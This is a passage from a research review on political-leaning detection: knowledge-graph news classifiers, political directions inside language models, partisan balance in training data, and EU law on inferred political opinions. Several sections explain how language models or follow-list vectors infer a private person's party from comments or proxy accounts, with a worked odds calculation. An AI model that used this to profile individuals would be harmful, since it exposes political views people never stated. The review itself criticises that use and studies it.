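The political graph did best on both SemEval and AllSides, as one would expect if the general graphs lacked useful political information. On SemEval it improved on the version without entities by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.3 for the general graphs. But its lead over Freebase was only about ten articles on SemEval and 19 on AllSides. On AllSides, other design choices mattered more than the graph. Replacing TransE with another training method, DistMult, made the system worse than the version without entities, and using a simpler neural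 network improved it by a full point.

The political graph also covers fewer of the entities in each article, so part of its advantage may come from leaving out irrelevant entities rather than from its political content.

Feng and colleagues found that keeping just 10% to 20% of the statements in the political graph preserved most of the gain. That is one or two statements per entity, so the system may need little more than each politician's party. They also found that vectors from ten rounds of TransE training gave better results than random ones, which shows that the positions of KGAP's vectors matter and that the system isn't just memorising which names appear in which kind of article.

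### Scorecards as a training target

*PAR* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with the same lead author, uses the scorecards differently. Its graph has 1,069 entities and 9,248 links, and it keeps the two organisations' 1,456 grades separate from those links. KGAP's graph has 1,455 more statements than PAR's has links, one fewer than the number of grades, so the two systems probably contain nearly the same political facts.

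KGAP uses TransE to fit each grade as one of many statements, while PAR trains its vectors to predict the grades. Each entity in PAR starts with a RoBERTa vector of the first paragraph of its Wikipedia article, and a neural network combines this with information from linked entities. Training also encourages opposite predictions for a legislator's support for conservative and liberal values, and similar vectors for linked entities.

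Using PAR's vectors in KGAP raised its accuracy from 89.6% to 91.3% on SemEval and from 86.0% to 86.8% on AllSides. KGAP already had the grades, so new political facts can't explain much of the gain. More likely, training on the grades gave them more influence, or the Wikipedia paragraphs helped. However, KGAP's simpler neural network did slightly better on AllSides without PAR's vectors.

Feng and colleagues also removed parts of PAR and measured how well it predicted grades left out of training.

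| Training goals | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grades only | 78.1% |
| Grades and opposite values | 79.5% |
| Grades and similar linked entities | 76.0% |
| All three | 80.8% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 146 grades, a tenth of the total. The full version therefore got four more right than the version trained only on grades, which is too few to show that the extra goals help. Removing links for party, home state, office or appointments clearly lowered accuracy, but removing those for terms in office did not. Leaving out some of either organisation's grades also lowered accuracy.

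Feng and colleagues also predicted how members of Congress would vote on bills, training on the 2015–2016 Congress and testing on the next one. Always predicting "yes" was right 77.4% of the time. Combining the text of the bill with a TransE vector of the legislator gave 80.1%, while combining it with the legislator's Wikipedia description gave 87.6%. A legislator's description normally names a party, so the political information is easy to find. TransE may have mixed it with other information, as it does in the averaging example with two senators.

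PAR reached 89.9%, but its lead is hard to interpret. The scorecards grade legislators largely on their votes and cover the Congress used for the test, so PAR's training data partly summarised the votes it had to predict. Many of its errors were on members who voted against their party, which suggests that it mainly predicts the party line.

### Separate liberal and conservative graphs

In *KHAN*, Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2023) argue that a single political graph is not enough because liberals and conservatives interpret the same entities differently. They built one graph from 219,915 posts on Reddit's liberal forum and another from 276,156 posts on its conservative forum. Each has about 6,000 entities and 30,000 statements. The graphs reflect how each camp talks about a politician, so the information they add is closer to tone than to recorded affiliation.

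KHAN first mixes general knowledge from YAGO into the vector for a name. It then makes two versions, one with the liberal graph's vector for that entity and one with the conservative graph's, and learns how to combine them. A separate part of the system analyses the words in each sentence, then the sentences in the article, and then their relation to the title.

KHAN's accuracy was 95.2% on SemEval and 92.6% on a larger version of AllSides with 14,783 articles. Ko and colleagues added the sentence stage, then the title stage, then the outside knowledge, and each improved accuracy, though they show these results only in charts. The last step added YAGO and both political graphs at once, so the political graphs' own contribution is unknown. They also didn't compare two separate graphs with one merged graph, which would have tested their main idea.

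They did vary the amount of each kind of knowledge, but the results are ambiguous. Two settings, α and β, control the general and political knowledge. The first step of the published formula is

new vector = (1 − α) × word vector + α × general knowledge vector,

and the step for political knowledge uses β in the same way. Accuracy on SemEval was lowest when both settings were 1. Ko and colleagues describe this as the case with no outside knowledge, but according to the formula it is the case with the most. If the formula is right, the experiment shows that too much outside knowledge does harm.

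KGAP beat BERT, an older language model, by 5.5 percentage points on SemEval, but most of that gain could come from using a better language model rather than from political knowledge. When Ko and colleagues ran RoBERTa by itself, it scored 89.2%, almost the same as KGAP's 89.6%.

### What Wikipedia2Vec added

In *Generative Entity-to-Entity Stance Detection with Knowledge Graph Augmentation*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2022) measured the effect of adding Wikipedia2Vec to a system that reads a sentence from a news article and lists who expresses a positive or negative view of whom, such as "Joe Biden, negative, Donald Trump". The output counts as correct only if it includes every such view in the sentence and gives each entity's standard name.

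The system is based on BART, another language model, which got 7.3% of cases right when given only the sentence. Adding the surrounding sentences raised accuracy to 9.7%, listing the entities' standard names raised it to 11.3%, and adding a graph of who does what in the article raised it to 13.62%. Zhang and colleagues then added 500-dimensional Wikipedia2Vec vectors for the entities, to supply background such as party affiliation, and accuracy rose to 13.74%.

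The last gain amounts to about two of the 1,378 test cases. Accuracy varied by about 0.2 percentage points between runs, so the gain could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the version with Wikipedia2Vec was best on four of six measures, but its leads were all small. In their example of how Wikipedia helps, the system identified "the state" in an article as Wisconsin, which isn't about party either.

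This is only weak evidence that Wikipedia2Vec lacks political information. The main difficulty was finding the right entities, and knowing a politician's party doesn't help much with that. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the right entities, the accuracy of a related version rose from 12.0% to 31.8%. BART had probably also learned the parties of famous politicians from its training text, which would make the same information in Wikipedia2Vec redundant.

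Older results in the KGAP paper support the same conclusion. A simpler type of neural network scored 81.6% or 83.3% on SemEval, depending on which word vectors it used. Two versions with entity vectors that drew on Wikipedia2Vec scored 81.7% and 81.3%.

The stances helped to predict politicians' parties. In the articles Zhang and colleagues studied, more than 90% of the views politicians expressed about the other party were negative. The researchers hid some politicians' parties and guessed them from the stances. A positive view between such a politician and a known Democrat counted towards "Democrat", as did a negative view between that politician and a known Republican. The guesses became more accurate as more of the other politicians' parties were known. Wikipedia2Vec can't use this information because its links don't distinguish praise from attack.

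### Judging news by who shares it

Social data can also replace much of the information in an article's text. For *Encoding Social Information with Graph Convolutional Networks for Political Perspective Detection*, Li and Goldwasser collected the 10,385 AllSides articles that KGAP later used and removed the outlets' names. They then found 1,604 Twitter users who had each shared at least 100 of the articles, and recorded which of 135 political accounts these users followed. On average, 23 users shared each article.

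Li and Goldwasser's best text model labelled 74.6% of articles correctly as left, centre or right. A network that used only sharing and following data, with no article text, reached 88.7%, and combining the two gave 91.7%. The social network alone was more accurate than KGAP, which used both the text and a political knowledge graph. Even when they kept only a tenth of the test articles' links to sharers, or about two per article, the combined system reached 81.5%.

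Part of this success may come from recognising outlets. Ko and colleagues explain that AllSides labels articles by outlet. The collection covers only 86 outlets. If the same people regularly share articles from one website, the system can learn that website's label from the training articles without learning anything about the sharers' politics.

A version trained without any article labels avoids this problem. Li and Goldwasser labelled only the political leanings of the 135 accounts, and the model inferred the leanings of articles from who followed those accounts and who shared what. Its accuracy was 67.0% with the social network alone and 72.2% with text added, compared with 40.1% for always answering "centre". This is the best evidence here that data on who people follow contains political information about news, because labelled articles can't explain the result.

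Baly and colleagues found outlets' own articles more useful than social data, though the two were complementary. This may be partly because they used followers' self-descriptions, which seldom show a person's politics as clearly as a list of the politicians that person follows.

Social methods have trouble with new outlets and users. In *An Interactive Framework for Profiling News Media Sources*, Mehta and Goldwasser (2023) tested a network of outlets, articles and users on coverage of Black Lives Matter. None of the test outlets, articles or users was linked to the training data, and the network labelled only 46.8% of outlets correctly as left, centre or right.

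To improve it, they added links between like-minded users, without labelling any more outlets. A program grouped similar users, and the language model GPT-3 summarised what each one was saying. A person then picked out the users who actually agreed, and GPT-3 used these choices to add more users to the groups. The best version had an accuracy of 49.4%, hardly an improvement. Another version had an accuracy of 48.7%, and its scores are exactly what a system would get by giving every outlet the same label.

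A second measure, macro F1, improved more, from 27.4% to 45.1%. It gives equal weight to left, centre and right, so a system that always gives the same answer can't score above a third. The increase means that the new links helped the system distinguish the three groups. But the three other human-assisted versions scored only 32% to 34%, about the same as the best version without human help, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

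### Facts about Swiss legislators

In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) gave a language model facts from a knowledge graph as text instead of vectors. They asked GPT-5 to place 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left), and compared its answers with positions calculated from 1,000 votes. The basic question already included each member's name, party and party bloc. The graph added facts such as committees, canton and home city.

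| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Everyone at the overall average | 2.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 with graph facts | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 with three example members | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 with both | 0.58 |
| Everyone at their party's average | 0.30 |

The graph facts reduced the average error by 0.03, while three labelled examples, members with their correct scores, reduced it by 0.14. The facts did help with the worst mistakes. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors, fell from 1.03 to as low as 0.86. However, adding a summary of the proposals each member had sponsored increased the average error to 0.83, so more facts did not always help.

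Using the average score of each member's party as the prediction was far more accurate than any of the language models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because that average is calculated from the correct scores, which GPT-5 didn't have. It shows how much a single recorded party affiliation can indicate about a politician once the parties' positions are known. GPT-5 already had each member's party, so the graph had little to add.

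The improvement in the table may not come entirely from the graph. GPT-5 first turned the facts into a short summary, and the published examples also describe what each party stands for. One calls the Swiss People's Party right-wing and conservative, information that was presumably already in GPT-5's training data. However, using the raw graph data worked almost as well, with an average error of 0.73.

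Yuan and colleagues found that graph facts helped a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, more than they helped GPT-5. The facts reduced Qwen3-8B's root mean square error by up to 22%, from 1.52 to about 1.18. GPT-5 had an error of 1.03 without them, so switching to the larger model reduced the error more than adding the facts did.

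## Language models, bias audits and political profiling

Large language models such as GPT-5 learn from both encyclopedias and online discussions, so the contrast between Wikipedia2Vec and SocialVec doesn't apply to them. This mix makes it harder to trace a political leaning to its source. It also lets anyone with a chatbot guess a stranger's politics, which once required collecting follow lists and training a classifier.

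### Encyclopedias and forums in one training set

A few developers publish their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose main training mix has 5.9 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). According to *SwaFlow* (2026), 76% of this mix comes from Common Crawl's web pages and 0.04% from English Wikipedia. An earlier collection in the same series was 2.9% Reddit and 0.1% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, according to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). The small research models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) were trained on a mix with much more of both, 11.9% Reddit and 6.0% Wikipedia. The true shares of Reddit and Wikipedia text are probably higher in every case, because crawled web pages include copies of encyclopedia articles and forum threads.

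These language models learn from what people write, and their listed sources don't include lists of the accounts people follow. The models can still learn about partisan affinity when people write about it, for example by complaining that conservatives run a restaurant chain.

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested how far partisan text can shift a model's political leaning. They collected six sets of text of similar size from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news sites and Reddit forums. They then trained separate copies of their main models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on each set, keeping everything else the same. Those models are now several generations old, but the experiment was unusually well controlled.

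They measured the results with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it complete a sentence about whether it agreed with each statement, and compared the probabilities it assigned to words like "agree" and "disagree".

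Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's political leaning. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums, but most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed its social score by 1.60 on average and news text by 0.64. News text had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 on average, compared with 0.61 for Reddit text. Training for longer on more partisan text didn't push the scores to the extremes.

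The different versions of RoBERTa also made different mistakes when Feng and colleagues trained them to detect hate speech and misinformation. Left- and right-leaning versions were each stricter with misinformation from outlets of the opposite leaning. Combining versions with different leanings detected misinformation with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the best partisan version alone. None of the six sets came from an encyclopedia, so the experiment can't show how much Wikipedia contributes to a model's leaning.

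### The political balance of training data

Training on deliberately partisan text can affect a model's political leanings, but ordinary training data might be balanced. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) took large samples of the training data for Olmo 3 and two other models and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

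| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Falcon 2, main training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, main training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, examples of following instructions | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |

The true ratios could be higher, because the labelling missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones on a test set of news articles. The last row fits the earlier finding that chatbots lean further left than models without chatbot training. Olmo 3's instruction data has less political content than its main training data, but that content is much more one-sided.

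Ceron and colleagues also compared the training data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, they scored the data by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the sum of the two. If 60 documents support a policy and 40 oppose it, the score is 0.2. They scored the models by their answers to 239 statements from European voting advice websites. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model and its own training data averaged 0.88.

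This is weaker evidence that models copy the politics of their data than it looks, because the scores of the main training sets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Each model would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. The same problem weakens Rozado's link between Wikipedia's tone and OpenAI's embeddings. The older experiment on RoBERTa is better evidence of causation because only the text changed.

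How far left a model seems also depends on the test. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how 42 models would vote on 1,221 measures that reached the floor of Congress, and places the models on the same map as 1,327 legislators. The models spanned nearly the whole gap between the two parties, with GPT 5.4 among the most conservative.

### Political directions inside language models

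A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can look for a political direction in these as they do in word vectors. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, did this for three small open models. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the activations of every attention head, a unit that combines information from different words in the text (Llama 2, one of the three models, has 1,024). For each head, they fitted a weighted sum of its activations to the DW-NOMINATE scores of half the politicians and tested it on the other half.

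The best head in each model had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, and averaging the 32 best heads gave 0.86 to 0.89. With the scores shuffled at random, the correlation was about 0.15.

Party alone could account for most of the 0.85 correlation. Almost every Democrat in that Congress had a score to the left of every Republican's. If the parties were equal in size, a method that separated them perfectly but ordered members within each party at random would get a correlation of 0.75. The heads did better, so they seem to contain some information about differences within the parties, but less than 0.85 suggests.

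More surprisingly, when Kim and colleagues applied the same weights, without retraining, to the activations for 400 news outlets, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.80 with the ratings of Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels judge articles. For Wikipedia2Vec, the correlation with Pew's 2019 survey was only 0.28. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Ad Fontes rates content and Pew measured audiences, and the language models' training text probably described many outlets as liberal or conservative. But a direction learned from hundreds of politicians clearly can rank outlets, which strengthens the case for using one in Wikipedia2Vec in place of Trump and Obama.

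Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier trained on activations from one of the model's middle layers distinguished Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.935. Scoring tweets along the line from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one gave an AUC of 0.715 in the same layer. This second method, which is close to subtracting one anchor from another, therefore missed much of the political information, even though it averaged over thousands of examples. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time, although many tweets contain no clue. If tweets by the same member were in both the training and the test data, some of the classifier's success may come from recognising individual members' habits.

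Other recent studies examine how general these directions are. Nourji (2026) looks for them in text about members of the European Parliament and checks whether the same attention heads are involved. Zhang, in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tests whether moving a model along such a direction changes how it performs political tasks such as detecting bias. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, warn that a single axis can mix up different political concepts, so they use several dimensions.

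### Audits and proxies for party

An audit for political bias has to test the vectors that the product uses. A news recommender may learn its own vectors from what people click, share or follow. In that case, finding no partisan pattern in the outlets' Wikidata vectors doesn't show whether the recommender favours one party. The French recommender that Faverjon and colleagues trained, for instance, separated left-wing from right-wing users without any political data.

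Deleting party labels doesn't solve the problem either. SocialVec never had any, and removing the accounts of politicians and news outlets would still leave many proxies, which are non-political facts that reveal a person's party. In the sample of Twitter users with party labels, the five accounts most distinctive of Republicans were Chick-fil-A, the country singer Carrie Underwood, the former football player Tim Tebow, and two accounts connected with the sports site Barstool Sports.

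Each account's PMI value measures how strongly following it is associated with political affiliation. The PMI between following Chick-fil-A and being a Republican was 1.15. The published values only make sense as logarithms to base 2, so Republicans were 2^1.15, or about 2.2, times as common among Chick-fil-A's followers as in the whole sample. Since 24% of the sample was Republican, about 53% of these followers were, and guessing "Republican" from this one account would be wrong almost half the time.

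Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. The odds that a random user in the sample is a Republican are 0.24/0.76 = 0.32. Following Chick-fil-A raises them to 0.53/0.47 = 1.14, or by a factor of about 3.6. Carrie Underwood's PMI was 1.14, so following her account has nearly the same effect. If the two clues were independent within each party, someone who followed both would have odds of

0.32 × 3.6 × 3.6 = 4.1,

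which is a probability of about 80%. Adding Tim Tebow would raise it to about 93%. The real figures are probably lower, because country music and Chick-fil-A appeal to many of the same people regardless of party. But most users in this sample followed dozens of other accounts, so a classifier has plenty of other clues.

A more thorough remedy is to remove the political direction from the vectors. Tam tried this by deleting the partisan direction from Llama's activations while the model completed sentences. The model then completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a neutral description of a senator from Vermont. But it still completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and its completion about repealing Obamacare leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild it from other information.

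Pushing the activations along the direction, instead of deleting it, also changed the answers to some questions that don't mention politics. The model suggested moving to Austin, Portland, Denver or Seattle when Tam pushed it left, and to Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City or Tulsa when pushed right. Its answers about cars and home energy did not differ in this way. The method is erratic, though. The model still argued against repealing Obamacare when pushed right.

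To check whether a deletion has worked, an auditor can train a new classifier on the altered vectors and test whether it still predicts party for accounts left out of the training. The auditor can use politicians and news outlets as the labeled accounts, without collecting private users' political views. If the new classifier does well, proxies for party remain in the vectors. Removing all of them would also remove much of the information a music service could use to predict who likes country music.

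### Guessing a stranger's party from ordinary conversation

The main harm from accurate affinity vectors is that they can reveal political opinions people never stated. SocialVec predicted users' party labels with an AUC of 0.798, but it needed their follow lists and more than a thousand labelled examples. A language model can make similar predictions from a few comments, with no extra training.

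In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on this task. They used arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had listed themselves as Democrats or Republicans. They also chose 1,992 Reddit users whose comments had been well received in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, and collected what these users had written elsewhere on the site. The models read one text at a time, guessed the author's party and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The most successful method classified each person by a majority vote among only the texts with the highest confidence.

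The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores. F1 combines the share of the model's guesses for a party that are correct with the share of that party's supporters it identifies. Random guessing would score 0.5 here, and a perfect score is 1.

| Basis for the guess | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One person's texts on other topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One person's texts on politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

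On Reddit, a person's comments on other topics revealed their political leaning nearly as well as their comments on politics did. Some of these other topics are close to politics, and on Debate.org religion was the most revealing of them, at 0.742. Sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. Lee and colleagues also used trained classifiers to remove texts that might contain explicit politics, and the models still did well.

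GPT-4o was most confident about texts with words such as "tax" and "abortion", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats and Republicans used some of these words, such as "abortion", about equally often, so the model must be using what people say about a topic as well as how often they mention it.

The Reddit figures probably overstate how well models could infer the party preferences of the general public. The users were active and popular in partisan forums, so they are likely to express their politics more clearly than most people. Both datasets also contained only supporters of the two parties, and the models had to choose between them. Applied to the general public, they would assign a party to many people who have none. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable.

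A wrong guess about a person's politics can also do harm. If an employer assumed that applicants who followed Chick-fil-A were Republicans and rejected them for it, nearly half of those rejected would be Democrats, based on the SocialVec sample.

### Inferred opinions in EU law

EU law treats many inferred political opinions like stated ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has "manifestly made public" the data.

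The EU's Court of Justice interprets this protection broadly. In 2022 it ruled in a Lithuanian case that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation, which the GDPR protects in the same way as political opinions. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else, so an inference doesn't have to be certain to be protected.

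The closest case to political vectors concerns Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, which from 2017 used an algorithm to estimate people's political affinities from social and demographic data. One person, whom it had linked to a party without consent, was offended and sued for €1,000. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people must show they suffered damage to get compensation for a breach of the GDPR, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious.

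Public follow lists are a harder case. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court held that people don't make their interests manifestly public just by visiting a website. Clicking a "like" button does so only if they have chosen settings that show such activity to everyone. A public follow might pass this test, but the user never published the party affinity calculated from 200 follows.

The rules for advertising are stricter. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, allows online political adverts to be targeted with personal data only if the data came from the person concerned and that person gave separate, explicit consent. It forbids profiling based on political opinions or other sensitive data, even with consent. Meta and Google stopped running political adverts in the EU because of the regulation. For commercial adverts, the Digital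 Services Act bans online platforms from targeting people through profiling based on sensitive data. A company therefore can't legally use SocialVec to identify likely Republicans on a platform in the EU and show them adverts for pickup trucks.

The law covers other uses less clearly. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data such as faces, but not from follow lists or forum posts. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, such as pasting a neighbour's comments into a chatbot out of curiosity. It is debatable whether a recommender processes political opinions if it sorts posts using vectors that separate the parties but never calculates a party score for any user. Language models raise a similar difficulty, because their training data inevitably contains information about some people's politics. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed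 a new GDPR exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training data despite efforts to keep it out.

### Uses for the same vectors

Affinity vectors also have legitimate uses, such as showing readers which side an unfamiliar news site appeals to, as SocialVec did for almost all the outlets in Pew's surveys. The score has to come with a warning that it describes the site's audience and not the quality of its reporting, since a careful newspaper can have mostly Republican readers.

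Researchers could also study polarisation by comparing vectors trained on follow lists from different years, to see whether a brand or a singer had become more partisan. Lee and colleagues suggest using language models in a similar way, to trace how cultural terms such as "swifties" (Taylor Swift's fans) become politically charged. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) uses the associations in language models to reconstruct how people with different social and demographic profiles vote.

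It is difficult to keep these benefits without the risk to privacy. SocialVec discards the identities of the 1.3 million users it learned from, so publishing the vectors doesn't expose them. The risk is to people whose follow lists someone looks up later, because a classifier can predict their politics from just the average vector of the accounts they follow. Publishing a political score for each of the 200,000 accounts, instead of its vector, would hardly help, because anyone could average the scores and get the same prediction. Logistic regression relies on a weighted sum, and the weighted sum of an average vector is the same as the average of the separate weighted sums.

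Publishing scores only for news outlets would better protect people from political profiling. More than a third of the Twitter users whom Eady and colleagues surveyed followed no media accounts, so nobody could infer their politics from these scores. Readers could still look up a news site's audience, but researchers would lose the data on brands and singers that they need to study how politics spreads into everyday life.
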